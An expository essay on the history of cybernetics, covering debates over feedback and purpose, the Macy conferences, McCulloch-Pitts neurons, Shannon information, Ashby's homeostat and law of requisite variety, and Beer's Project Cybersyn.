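Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, examined the paper seven years later because *Cybernetics* had made it important. His *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) went through its definitions one at a time. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied without Bigelow in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), and Taylor wrote a rejoinder. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he emphatically objected to almost everything in their paper.

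Some of the objections did little damage to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's argument. Taylor noticed that, by their definition, a perfectly still object "behaves" if other things move around it, but they had already admitted that the definition was too broad to be useful until adjectives narrowed it.

His complaint about goals was more serious. Their definition of a goal depended on the word "correlation", which they had not defined and which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some relation. Almost anything that comes to a stop stands in some relation to another object. A driverless car with a jammed throttle that runs into a wall has used its own energy and reached a definite position with respect to the wall, and only the observer's interpretation prevents us from calling the wall its goal.

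Taylor also gave the example of a magnetic compass needle, which returns to north after every disturbance. Rosenblueth and Wiener had reserved purpose for active behaviour, and they classed the needle as passive, since it supplies no energy of its own. They nevertheless said it seemed desirable to call its motion purposeful, with its resting position as the goal. As Nahas notes, they had to revise their classification to do so.

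I think von Glasersfeld has the better answer. He argues that the earth's magnetic field alone determines where a compass needle points, whereas a feedback device compares a signal with a reference value of its own. But one has to know something about a device's internal workings to say that it makes a comparison, and the 1943 method did not consider internal workings.

Taylor also objected that people can seek things that do not exist. A woman might spend an afternoon looking for a key that somebody melted down last week. She can never reach a final position with respect to the key, and the key sends her no signals. The example of a thermostat partly answers this objection. If it is set to 30 degrees in a room that the heater can only bring to 22, the goal state never occurs, but the loop still works and the error remains. A torpedo in an empty sea is a harder case, because without a ship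 there is no error to correct.

In the 1970s, William Powers developed a psychology from negative feedback. In his account, as von Glasersfeld reports it, a system acts to bring what it senses into line with an internal representation of a goal state. The woman's goal is then something like the sight of the key in her hand, which she can represent whether or not the key exists. Taylor's objection therefore holds against the 1943 wording, but feedback theory in general can answer it.

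Taylor also thought that talk of purpose added nothing. He wrote that in a feedback mechanism the effects of its behaviour "themselves enter as causal factors on its behavior", which is ordinary causation. Von Glasersfeld replies that the same effect can lead to different behaviour, depending on the reference value. He is right that it can, since a temperature of 20 degrees will start a heater set to 22 and stop one set to 18. But the setting is itself a present cause, so Taylor can accept the correction and keep his point. A better defence of talk of purpose is that it makes prediction easier. Anyone who knows the setting can predict what the heater will do without tracing its wiring or working through a list of causes.

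The best-known passage in the reply describes a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. If the man dodges left and the car follows, an observer has the same grounds for saying that the car is after the man, whether a person or a machine is steering. The car's turn also rules out many other descriptions, such as that it was heading for the wall behind him.

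It does not answer all of them. The driver might want to kill the man, or only to frighten him, or to grab his briefcase, and the car could follow the same path until the last second. The driver knows which he wants without watching his own steering. In the rejoinder Taylor made a similar point, that an agent does not have to infer his own purpose by observing his behaviour. He accepted the rebuke that he had criticised their idea of purpose without giving his own, and offered an analysis based on the agent's beliefs and desires. He used "belief" broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him even if he had never thought about the chair. He got the idea from a similar analysis by the philosopher C. J. Ducasse in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*.

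Taylor added that the cyberneticians' idea was old. In 1917, Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* had reviewed a virtually identical thesis, whose examples included the thermostat and the steam-engine governor. Perry's own definition of purpose also required that an action agree with what the agent expects. Wiener had known Perry at Harvard, and Nahas argues that the 1943 account continued a school of American psychology and philosophy to which Perry belonged. The link with engineering was new, and it brought a theory of when such systems fail.

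After the exchange, the car argument still supported a limited claim, that a machine and a person can pursue a target in the same observable way. Taylor was right that the definition of a goal covered too much, and the concession about the compass made this problem worse.

### Marbles, pendulums and the source of goals

Philosophers who liked the general idea tried to repair the definition. Nagel identified goal-directed systems by two signs. Their behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts when something threatens the goal. The control of water in the blood shows both. When a mammal drinks, its kidneys remove more water, and when it sweats, its muscles release some, so its blood stays about 90 per cent water.

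A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when pushed in any direction, so returning to the same state after a disturbance is not enough to give a system a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and follows the attempts to solve it. Nagel conceded that without a further condition nearly every process would count as goal-directed, and proposed that independent variables must govern the system. Bedau answers with a pendulum on a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature. Temperature and gravity are independent, but nobody would say that the rubber band gave the pendulum a goal. If the condition requires two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it meets the condition and still has no goal.

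Nagel's last repair was to require that the balance of forces come from the way the system is built. A governor disconnected from its engine, for example, no longer responds to the engine's speed. Bedau points out that a marble likewise no longer returns to the bottom of a smashed bowl. He concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to define goals in purely descriptive terms, without any notion of value.

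The 1943 classification was in one way less open to counterexamples than Nagel's. It required active behaviour, which excluded the marble and all of Bedau's pendulums, but Rosenblueth and Wiener lost this advantage when they accepted the compass as purposeful. Requiring a source of energy is still not enough, since a candle flame burns its own fuel and recovers its shape after a draught. That leaves the requirement that an error signal control the behaviour. But Rosenblueth and Wiener had written in 1945 that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input, so nobody can be sure from outside that a device compares its state with a goal. An account based only on behaviour therefore has to include compasses. Excluding them requires examining the internal mechanism, and Powers's version works because he did this.

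Biologists made a similar choice. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems, so that his colleagues could say that a turtle came ashore to lay its eggs without implying that a future event caused its behaviour. Ernst Mayr later called behaviour teleonomic if it owed its goal-directedness to a program, which in an organism meant its genes. A genetic program exists before the behaviour it guides, and in 1974 Mayr declared the problem of teleology entirely resolved. Both men credited cybernetics, though Nahas finds that neither kept its most distinctive features. Von Glasersfeld objects that Mayr's definition leaves out whatever an animal learns for itself.

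Nahas's own objection is that a goal must belong to an agent. A knife has a purpose because somebody made it for cutting, whereas an organism grows and keeps itself alive by its own activity. The torpedo steers itself, but a navy decided that it should hit ships. On this view, an account based on machines assumes the purpose it was supposed to explain. A defender of the feedback account can reply that it explains how a system pursues a goal, and that design, evolution or learning explains where the goal came from. This reply is reasonable, but it means that feedback explains less about purpose than Bateson believed.

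Cziko is sympathetic to the cyberneticians, but in *The Things We Do* he too lists questions they left open, including how a system represents its purpose and where that purpose comes from. He adds that the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* has no entry for "purpose" except "purpose tremor."

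## What happened at the Macy conferences?

McCulloch, Bateson and Mead were in the audience when Rosenblueth presented the feedback account of purpose at a medical meeting in New York in May 1942. After the war, McCulloch and others persuaded the meeting's sponsor, the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, to pay for a series of conferences on the subject. The group met ten times between March 1946 and April 1953, the first nine times at the Beekman Hotel in New York and the last time in Princeton.

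### Fremont-Smith's format

Frank Fremont-Smith organised the conferences for the Macy Foundation, whose main business was medical research. He thought that scientists in different fields urgently needed to understand one another, and he treated each meeting as an experiment in helping them do so. He kept a fixed core of members and planned for no more than five guests at a time. Members discussed unfinished work, tried the ideas in their own fields, and then reported back. Six months between meetings proved too short to collect enough data, so after the fifth meeting they met once a year.

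The 21 core members at the first meeting included mathematicians, neurophysiologists, psychologists and psychiatrists, two anthropologists, a sociologist and an ecologist. The one philosopher, F. S. C. Northrop, rarely spoke at later meetings. Randall Whitaker, in an essay for the American Society for Cybernetics, writes that most participants came from neurology or psychology. He finds no economist or political scientist among them, although Wiener and von Neumann had recommended their own theories to both professions.

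In *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, written for the last meeting, McCulloch admitted that as chairman he had deliberately given the floor to whoever disagreed. Malapi-Nelson quotes McCulloch's recollection that people left in tears and that one never came back. When Wiener once asked to finish his sentence, an angry listener told him not to stop the people interrupting him.

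McCulloch tried recording some of the early sessions but found nothing in the recordings he could print. Mead took notes in a private shorthand that nobody else could read. The main record of the first three meetings is therefore a summary that McCulloch wrote afterwards. At the sixth meeting, in 1949, the group made von Foerster its editor, partly so that he could practise his English, and he edited proceedings for publication from then on. Historians know the first five meetings, by most accounts the liveliest, mainly from letters and memories.

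The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy later sorted the known discussions by subject, and the American Society for Cybernetics reproduces his count. The largest group, 17 of about 54, concerned logical machines as models of the brain and the computer, a subject that came from McCulloch and Pitts. Another 11 concerned human and social communication, and only four were about information theory.

### The McCulloch-Pitts neuron

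In "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" (1943), McCulloch and Pitts simplified the neuron enough to describe it with logic. In their model, time passes in steps, and at each step a neuron either fires or does not. It fires if the number of excitatory signals from the previous step reaches its threshold, unless it also receives even one inhibitory signal.

Suppose two neurons each send one excitatory signal to a third. If the third has a threshold of 2, it fires only when both of the others have fired, which is the logical "and". If its threshold is 1, it fires when either has fired, which is "or". Inhibitory signals make "not" possible.

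McCulloch and Pitts illustrated this with a known illusion. A cold object that touches the skin only briefly can feel hot, but if it stays, it feels cold. A cold receptor and four other neurons are enough to reproduce this. In the table, the brief touch lasts for step 0 only, and the long touch starts at step 0 and continues.

| Neuron | Condition for firing | Brief touch | Long touch |
|---|---|---|---|
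| Cold receptor | The object is on the skin | Step 0 | Step 0 onwards |
| Relay A | The receptor fired one step ago | Step 1 | Step 1 onwards |
| Relay B | A fired one step ago and the receptor did not | Step 2 | Does not fire |
| "Hot" | B fired one step ago | Step 3 | Does not fire |
| "Cold" | A and the receptor both fired one step ago | Does not fire | Step 2 onwards |

If C(t) means that the receptor fires at step t, the two sensations are

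Hot(t) = C(t − 3) and not C(t − 2)
Cold(t) = C(t − 1) and C(t − 2)

Relay A gives the network a memory of one step. Neurons that excite each other in a ring can hold a signal for much longer, and at the first conference McCulloch suggested this might be how memory works. By 1953 he thought such loops could logically explain all memory but were physiologically improbable.

McCulloch and Pitts wrote the paper for psychologists and neurologists, who took little notice of it. Von Neumann used it in 1945 to describe the design of the EDVAC, an early computer that stored its own program. He summarized its main result by saying that a suitable finite network could carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words.

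### Von Neumann's letter

Von Neumann gave the first talk of the series in March 1946, on computers. In November he wrote to Wiener that he had been troubled for much of the year. Malapi-Nelson quotes the letter at length and reports that von Neumann showed it to Pitts before sending it.

Von Neumann thought the human brain was perhaps the most difficult object they could have chosen. He considered the theory of Turing, McCulloch and Pitts a great achievement, but said it had left the problem "rather worse than better than before". If every behaviour that anyone can describe can come from some network, watching behaviour cannot show which network a brain contains. Rosenblueth and Wiener had made the related point that different structures can give the same output.

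The alternative was to look inside the brain, but it was too complicated and the tools were too crude. Von Neumann compared neurological methods to studying the ENIAC, a room-sized computer, with nothing more delicate than a fire hose. He did not think studying an ant would help either, because although its nervous system is simpler, we know less about how it goes wrong and cannot ask it questions.

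He proposed that they study viruses instead. Viruses reproduce, and he believed that they could also find their way to food. He wanted to understand one as an engineer understands a drawing of a machine, down to the position of every nut and bolt. He guessed that a locomotive had tens of thousands of parts, and concluded that the task was not beyond human endurance.

No reply from Wiener is known. He and von Neumann probably met that December, and colleagues noticed afterwards that they had grown apart. Malapi-Nelson suspects a connection but admits he can only speculate. Von Neumann had also caused friction by using an offer from MIT, for which Wiener had lobbied, to get Princeton to pay for his computer.

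Von Neumann also tried to change the conferences. He had the group invite Max Delbrück, a physicist who studied the viruses that infect bacteria, and expected him to become a member. Delbrück came to the fifth meeting in 1948, where the first day was on language, and never returned. Years later he called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane."

That September, von Neumann made his doubts public in a lecture at a symposium in Pasadena, with McCulloch in the audience. The lecture was published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He asked whether the network for a given behaviour would fit inside the organism, and whether people could describe every kind of behaviour in words. His example was the recognition of a triangle. The 1943 result left both questions open, because it guarantees that a network exists only for behaviour that someone has already described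 exactly, and it sets no limit on the network's size.

Malapi-Nelson thinks that this criticism fatally damaged cybernetics. It certainly weakened the claim that McCulloch and Pitts had explained the brain. But the letter was private, the conferences continued for six more years, and the criticism did not apply to Wiener's theory of feedback.

### Digital or analogue?

The longest-running dispute was over whether the brain is a digital machine, as McCulloch and Pitts had modelled it. An analogue device represents a number by a continuous quantity, such as a length or a voltage, and a digital device by one of several separate stable states. A slide rule is analogue, and its maker has to build it about ten times as precisely to get one more decimal place. A mechanical adding machine is digital, and each extra wheel adds a place for the same amount of work as the last. However, a slide rule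 errs only in the final place, whereas a slipped wheel in an adding machine can turn 100 into 900.

At the first meeting the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard said that the brain was much more analogue than digital. In October 1947 the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler gave a stronger version of this view. Gestalt psychologists held that people perceive whole forms rather than separate parts, and Köhler attributed those forms to continuous electrical fields in the cortex. Pitts and McCulloch replied that he had no evidence. McCulloch later added that the areas of cortex such fields were meant to cover are not connected. The group treated Köhler so roughly that the psychologist Molly Harrower, who had wanted him there, threatened to resign.

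In 1949 von Neumann sent a message saying that the brain had too few neurons to account for human abilities, so part of the work must happen in the chemistry inside each cell. Pitts found a mistake in the calculation and the discussion stopped, but the question was a good one. John Stroud, a participant, estimated the size of human memory by supposing that a person takes in ten snapshots a second, each of perhaps 1,000 bits. Over seventy years that comes to about 2 × 10¹³ bits, or about 2,000 bits for each of the 10¹⁰ neurons McCulloch estimated were in the brain. A neuron that can only fire or not fire holds just one bit at a time. McCulloch's answer was that the brain stores memories as changes in the connections between neurons.

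Gerard opened the 1950 meeting by repeating his 1946 objection to treating the nervous system as purely digital, and Bateson had to ask what "digital" and "analogue" meant. Von Neumann had already suggested a more sensible position in a letter, that nerve impulses are digital while the chemical messengers in the blood are analogue. In his 1953 summary, McCulloch nevertheless presented discrete action as the only normal way for neurons to handle so much information, and he did not mention Gerard's dissent.

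McCulloch openly doubted his theory of how the brain recognises shapes, which relied on a scanning mechanism in the visual system. The British physicist Donald MacKay tested it in McCulloch's laboratory with a square that could swell and shrink at a chosen rate, or in time with the viewer's brain waves. If McCulloch was right, this should have disrupted the perception of form. It did not, though viewers saw strange distortions of colour. Answering a complaint that no theory of perception could be tested, McCulloch told the group, "I did propose one, and it is probably wrong."

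### Information and meaning

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, first attended as a guest in 1950. His theory measures information by how much uncertainty a message removes. A message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. So does a medical result that was equally likely to be good or bad, although it matters far more to the patient. Shannon deliberately left meaning out because a telephone engineer has to transmit whatever people choose to say.

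The measure of information is useful even for language. In English the letter after a q is nearly always u, so the u gives the reader almost no information. Shannon showed the group how much of printed English is predictable in this way. At the same meeting the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that listeners could still understand speech he had severely chopped and distorted. McCulloch later said that speech probably conveys no more than ten bits a second, while reproducing its sound exactly takes about a thousand.

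MacKay argued in 1951 that Shannon's measure of information was not enough, because the meaning of a message depends on what the receiver already knows and expects. News that the last train has gone changes the plans of a man with a ticket but not those of a man at home in bed. Shannon's measure gives a single figure based on how probable the message was. MacKay had two measures, one for the structure of a message and one for the weight of evidence behind it, and McCulloch reported that Shannon's was comparable only to the first.

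At the same meeting, Herbert Birch, who studied animal communication, tried to separate mere signalling from "true communication", which involves anticipation and intention. Rosenblueth and Bigelow objected that these were vague mental notions. A year later, when Ashby showed the group his homeostat, a machine that restored its own balance, Bigelow and Pitts pressed him to explain in what sense it learned. The group was now asking for the kind of inner account it had rejected from Birch.

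Those who wanted to leave meaning out generally won these arguments, according to the American Society for Cybernetics. Engineers could calculate their measure of information, and MacKay, though his objection was reasonable, had no comparably simple alternative. The question was still open at the last conference in 1953, when the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel read a paper on measuring semantic information. McCulloch wrote that he hoped the group would agree to use the term "quantity of information" very sparingly.

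### Models for the social sciences

At the first meeting, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld asked for a separate conference where social scientists could learn the new ideas. Bateson organised it that September, and the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton attended. Over the following years, members used feedback to explain market swings, arms races, and the banter that leads roosters and boys to fight. Anthropologists described isolated communities that used negative feedback to stay stable, through rules about kinship, praise, blame, hazing and eating.

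An arms race shows both the appeal and the difficulty of applying feedback models to society. Suppose each of two countries answers every 10 new ships of its rival with 12 of its own. The orders go 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 and keep growing. If each answers with 8, they go 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 and die away. The outcome depends on the ratio of response, but somebody has to measure that ratio, and real governments change their minds. Wiener explained that correlations between two series, with one shifted in time, can help show which influences the other, but he raised his usual objection that social records are too short. Even for chickens, the group found too few figures on pecking orders to settle a question about them. McCulloch recalled that at one conference the members grew so tired of far-fetched uses of feedback that they agreed to drop the subject for the rest of the meeting.

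They also argued about whether one scale can measure everything a person wants. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage presented a theory of decisions that assigned each outcome a single number, its utility. McCulloch had shown that six neurons in three inhibiting loops could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of numbers can represent those preferences, because A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's. Savage could have replied that his theory described how to choose well, which an animal with those preferences fails to do.

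Psychoanalysis met the most resistance. The psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie thought that every neurosis had at its core a process that repeated in a closed loop, which sounded like one of McCulloch's rings of neurons. Pitts found no coherent theory in what Kubie said, and Bateson found no objectivity. McCulloch complained that psychoanalysts offered no hypotheses that an experiment could disprove. By 1952 Kubie was presenting himself as a naturalist who observed emotions.

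Alex Bavelas had more success with the new concepts. He had arrived as a follower of the social psychologist Kurt Lewin, and by 1951 he was running game-like experiments on how small groups communicate. The concepts were usable there because he controlled the flow of messages and could compare it with the result. Some technical members worried that others were too impressed by the mathematics. Gerard warned in 1950 that the group had become overconfident, and Bigelow told the social scientists in 1952 that they had surrendered to a fascination with mathematics.

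### Wiener's break with McCulloch

Neither Wiener nor von Neumann attended after 1950. McCulloch opened the 1952 meeting by blaming absences on busy schedules and the secrecy of some members' projects. Malapi-Nelson suspects that this explanation may also have drawn attention away from the departures. In 1953 McCulloch said he wished Wiener were still with them, but understood that he was happily absorbed in relativity.

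Wiener had helped bring McCulloch to MIT to lead a group that included Pitts. Around the time McCulloch moved there, in 1952, Wiener abruptly cut off contact with McCulloch and the whole group, which mystified his colleagues. Pitts, who had been Wiener's doctoral student, took it very badly, and his career declined.

In their 2005 biography of Wiener, Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman suggest that his wife Margaret engineered the breach because she detested McCulloch's bohemian way of life. Their account needs some caution because it appeared half a century after the event, but it does explain why Wiener dropped the whole group at once, including a student he had championed. Neither an interest in relativity nor a scientific disagreement would explain that. However, Wiener had already missed the March 1951 conference, so he may have lost interest in the meetings before he quarrelled with McCulloch.

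### What the members agreed on

In his 1953 summary, McCulloch listed what he thought most members accepted. They shared a definition of feedback and knew that it can become unstable. They agreed that the important thing a feedback loop returns is information about the results of an action, not energy. They accepted that a network of idealised neurons can compute, and that the nervous system controls movement through many interlocking loops.

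McCulloch warned that readers would find this consensus more often in his summary than in the published discussions. He had called on people who disagreed, so the transcripts leave out those who understood and said nothing. He also wrote that the group had never been unanimous, except on logical truths and facts that only one person had observed. Its most notable agreement, he said, was that members had learned to know one another better and to "fight fair in our shirt sleeves."

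The conferences did not settle whether the brain is digital, how information relates to meaning, or whether psychoanalysis is a science. Whitaker argues that, apart from information theory and the name "cybernetics", they added little to the ideas of the 1942 meeting. Information theory is a large exception, because McCulloch counted the move from energy to information among the group's main discoveries. Whitaker is more convincing when he observes that the members arrived and left as mathematicians and psychologists, and that none claimed to have become a cybernetician.

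The last meeting was lively but confused. Hans-Lukas Teuber, a psychologist and assistant editor of the proceedings, thought the discussion had so little content that he threatened to resign if anyone published it. The editors compromised, and the final volume, published in 1955, contained only the papers.

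## What does Ashby's law of requisite variety say?

### The homeostat

In 1952 Ashby showed the Macy group the homeostat, a machine he had built four years earlier. It had four units, each sending current to the other three. A unit kept its settings while its reading stayed within a safe range. When the reading left that range, the unit switched to new settings at random, and after a short wait it switched again if the reading had not come back. According to Artificial Human Companions, a robotics blog, when someone moved the controls, the water-filled potentiometers (adjustable resistors) would wave about for a while and then settle into a new stable arrangement.

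Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, set out to explain how a nervous system could be a machine and still adapt. One of his examples is a student learning to use a microscope. When the object lies to the right of centre, the student has to push the slide further right, the reverse of what hands normally learn. Beginners are clumsy at this but learn it within a few days. An ordinary servomechanism could not make the change. If somebody reversed its connections, every correction would enlarge the error. A homeostat with reversed connections would leave its safe range, try other settings, and keep the first ones that worked.

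Ashby called this property ultrastability and compared it to natural selection. An unstable setting drives the machine out of range, which makes it switch to another setting, while a stable setting lasts. The homeostat did this without a model of its surroundings.

Random switching works with four units but takes too long with many. In The Santiago Boys' *Andy Pickering*, a 2022 interview, Pickering credits Ashby with showing that a large number of freely interacting things could take longer than the age of the universe to reach order. Suppose 100 variables each have an even chance of landing in range on each try. If all of them must land in range on the same try, success takes about 10³⁰ tries on average. If each variable can settle by itself and stay settled, all 100 settle in about eight tries on average. Ashby concluded that a brain's parts must be connected, but not too closely.

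Ashby's colleagues were not convinced by the homeostat. Bigelow thought it might be a beautiful replica of something, but "heaven only knows what." William Grey Walter, a British neurophysiologist, called it a sleeping machine, like a dog by the fire that stirs only when somebody prods it. Artificial Human Companions gives a good answer to Walter, which is that the dog will get up without a prod if hunger is one of the variables it has to keep in range. Bigelow's complaint is harder to answer, because the homeostat did not copy any known part of the brain. It showed only that random change and a rule for stopping can together produce adaptation.

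### The game

Ashby's best-known theorem limits what any regulator can achieve, whether it finds its responses by luck, design or evolution. A regulator is the part of a system that responds to disturbances so as to keep outcomes within limits. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes the regulator's work as blocking variety, the number of distinguishable states. For example, if you test two heated water baths for a day, the better bath is the one whose temperature record gives no clue about when somebody put in something cold.

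Ashby stated the theorem as a game played on a table of outcomes. Player D chooses a row, which represents a disturbance. Player R sees the choice and responds by choosing a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome, O. R tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

The theorem's one condition is that no column contains the same outcome twice, so for any fixed response, different disturbances give different outcomes. R therefore cannot succeed by giving the same response every time.

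The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the table has r rows and c columns. R's strategy picks one cell from each row, making r cells in total. A given outcome appears at most once in each column, so at most c of the chosen cells can contain it. The chosen cells must therefore contain at least r/c different outcomes.

If V stands for the logarithm of the variety, division becomes subtraction:

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

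This is the law of requisite variety. Ashby's short version was that "variety can destroy variety."

### Nine disturbances and three responses

Let D be a number from 0 to 8 and R be 0, 1 or 2, and let O = (D + R) mod 9, the remainder after dividing the sum by 9. For any fixed R, the nine disturbances give nine different outcomes, so the condition holds. The minimum is 9/3 = 3 outcomes, and this strategy reaches it:

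| Disturbance D | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome O | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Two outcomes would not be enough, since each can cover at most three of the nine disturbances. Two would still not be enough with a fourth response, because 9/4 is more than 2. With five responses R could hold the game to two outcomes, and with nine to one.

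Having enough variety does not guarantee success, because the responses must also suit the table. If the rule becomes O = 10D + R, the condition still holds, but all 27 cells contain different numbers. Every strategy then produces nine outcomes, and R's three responses cannot reduce that number.

The outcomes also have to be acceptable. Under the first rule, R can hold the game to three outcomes, but if only 0, 1 and 2 are safe, R cannot reach a safe outcome when D is 3, 4, 5 or 6. Ashby recognised this when he wrote that a good thermostat must keep the temperature both within close limits and within the desired ones.

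### The entropy form

Counting treats a daily disturbance and a once-in-a-century one alike. Ashby therefore proved the theorem again with Shannon's entropy, H, which takes account of how often things happen. H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. The total uncertainty about D and R together can be split in two ways:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

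Rearranging gives H(D|R) = H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). By the condition, once the response is fixed, the outcome varies at least as much as the disturbance, so H(O|R) ≥ H(D|R). Knowing the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain, so H(O) ≥ H(O|R). Together these steps give

H(O) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

In the example, if the nine disturbances are equally likely, H(D) is about 3.170 bits and H(R) is about 1.585. A fixed rule determines the response from the disturbance, so H(R|D) is zero. The minimum outcome entropy is therefore 1.585 bits, the entropy of three equally likely outcomes. If R chose at random, independently of the disturbance, H(R|D) would equal H(R) and the minimum would be the full 3.170 bits, because R's variety lowers the minimum only to the extent that it depends on the disturbance.

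Ashby concluded that a regulator can do no more than its capacity as a communication channel allows, and he connected this with Shannon's theorem on correcting noise in messages. In one of his exercises, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, or about 6.3 bits a second in total. Since this is normally enough to keep a ship safe, the reader is meant to estimate that gusts, traffic and shoals normally produce no more than that. This estimate again assumes that different threats need different responses.

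### Is it more than bookkeeping?

*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who take it for an empirical truth may miss good options. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. He called it trite in simple cases, such as a press photographer who needs twenty camera settings for twenty different kinds of shot, but thought it became useful in systems too large for intuition.

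What can be false is the claim that a real system meets the condition, and many do not. One of Ashby's own tables has five disturbances, and R can get the outcome *a* every time with only two responses, because one column contains *a* four times. For such cases he added a term for buffering, the variety that a system absorbs without any change of response. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the result in this form:

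V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here K is the buffering. Ashby contrasted a tortoise, whose shell meets every bite in the same way, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry each thrust. In the 2022 interview, Pickering summarises the law as saying that a controller needs as much variety as the system it controls. This is true of the fencer but not the tortoise, and a designer who believed it might never think of building a shell. Dewhurst's warning is therefore a fair criticism of this summary, though not of the full theorem.

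The law does not account for how bad each outcome is, because entropy depends only on the outcomes' probabilities. Suppose one heating system produces 19, 20 and 21 degrees equally often, and another produces exactly 20 degrees 99 per cent of the time and burns the house down the other 1 per cent. The second system is far worse, but its entropy is only 0.08 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for the first.

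It also covers delay only in part. If each disturbance is independent of the last and R always responds to the previous one, R's responses carry no information about the present disturbance, and the entropy form correctly allows no reduction in the entropy of the outcomes. But each round of the game starts afresh, so errors cannot carry over from one round to the next, and the game cannot reproduce the widening swings of a patient with purpose tremor.

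The law also does not deal with learning, because it assumes that R can already play the best strategy. In the example there are 3⁹ = 19,683 strategies, and only three of them limit the game to three outcomes. A homeostat that tried whole strategies at random would need about 6,561 tries on average to find one. If it could recognise each disturbance and its target outcomes were already set as 2, 5 and 8, it could learn the right move for each of the nine disturbances separately, in about 27 tries altogether.

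### What Touchette and Lloyd added

The physicists Touchette and Lloyd (2001), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, asked how much a controller gains from observing what it controls. Let X be the state of a system, C the controller's action and X′ the state afterwards. An open-loop controller acts without information about X, like a heater on a timer, while a closed-loop controller uses some. The information is I(X;C), the number of bits by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about X. Their main theorem is

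H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left side is the entropy reduction the controller achieves. ΔH_open is the largest reduction any blind action could achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of information can add at most one bit to that maximum.

The proof treats a controller with a sensor as a collection of blind controllers, one for each action C it may choose. Once the action is fixed, the controller can remove at most ΔH_open from the remaining uncertainty, so on average H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open. Since H(X′) is at least H(X′|C), the total reduction H(X) − H(X′) is at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open, which equals I(X;C) + ΔH_open.

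Their example is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the controller can leave alone or flip. A controller that cannot see the bit cannot reduce the uncertainty. A controller that sees the bit flips every 1 and always ends with 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, the information falls to 0.53 bits, and so does the reduction in entropy.

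This is close to what Ashby had already proved. His H(R) − H(R|D) is the information the response carries about the disturbance, and his buffering term K corresponds to ΔH_open. Ashby assumed a value for K, whereas Touchette and Lloyd defined it from the actions available to the controller. They also allowed actions with uncertain effects and worked out when a controller reaches the limit.

They then simulated a chaotic system, in which small differences grow at every step, with a controller that nudged it towards a fixed point. At one of the four points they tried, differences grow by a factor of about 1.7 per step, so by the theorem the controller cannot hold the system within an interval narrower than 1.7 times the resolution of its sensor. The controller came close to this limit when the sensor rounded its readings, but did clearly worse when the readings contained random noise.

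Touchette and Lloyd left memory, learning and adaptation to future work, and noted that a designer may want to minimise something other than entropy. Their theorem shows only that a successful controller may need information about the system, which is weaker than the claim that a good regulator must contain a model of that system.

### Beer and Project Cybersyn

Ashby applied the law to politics, writing that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly said to be total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more." He liked this claim for being exact and left its truth to be tested later. It is less exact than it looks because the amount of control depends on who counts as the regulator, and officials who share a dictator's aims add their responses to his.

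The British management theorist Stafford Beer turned the idea into a theory of organisation. Beer ran a steel factory and had used mathematical methods to improve its output, but these could not help it adapt when customers stopped buying what it made. Ashby had described the brain as an organ of adaptation, so Beer decided that a factory needed a brain too. Pickering recounts that Beer and a colleague, Gordon Pask, tried to use a pond as that brain. They fed iron filings to water fleas so that magnets could carry signals about the factory into the pond, but the fleas excreted the iron and fouled the water.

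Beer's later Viable System Model, a plan for organising any institution in levels, relied on variety instead. Suppose a ministry oversees 100 factories, each of which can be in any of ten conditions. Together they have 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of conditions, or about 332 bits, while a ministry with a thousand possible orders has about 10 bits. If different conditions need different responses, the factories have to do most of the regulating themselves. Beer wanted them to have as much freedom as possible without the organisation falling apart.

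In the early 1970s, Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile brought in Beer to apply the model to its nationalised industries, a effort that became Project Cybersyn. Factories sent production figures to Santiago, where an operations room was meant to let people study forecasts and revise their models of the economy. Proposals were to pass back and forth between the levels until something workable emerged, and Pickering says the room was never meant for issuing orders. The model was also supposed to repeat inside each factory, but as far as he knows, nobody fully put that into practice.

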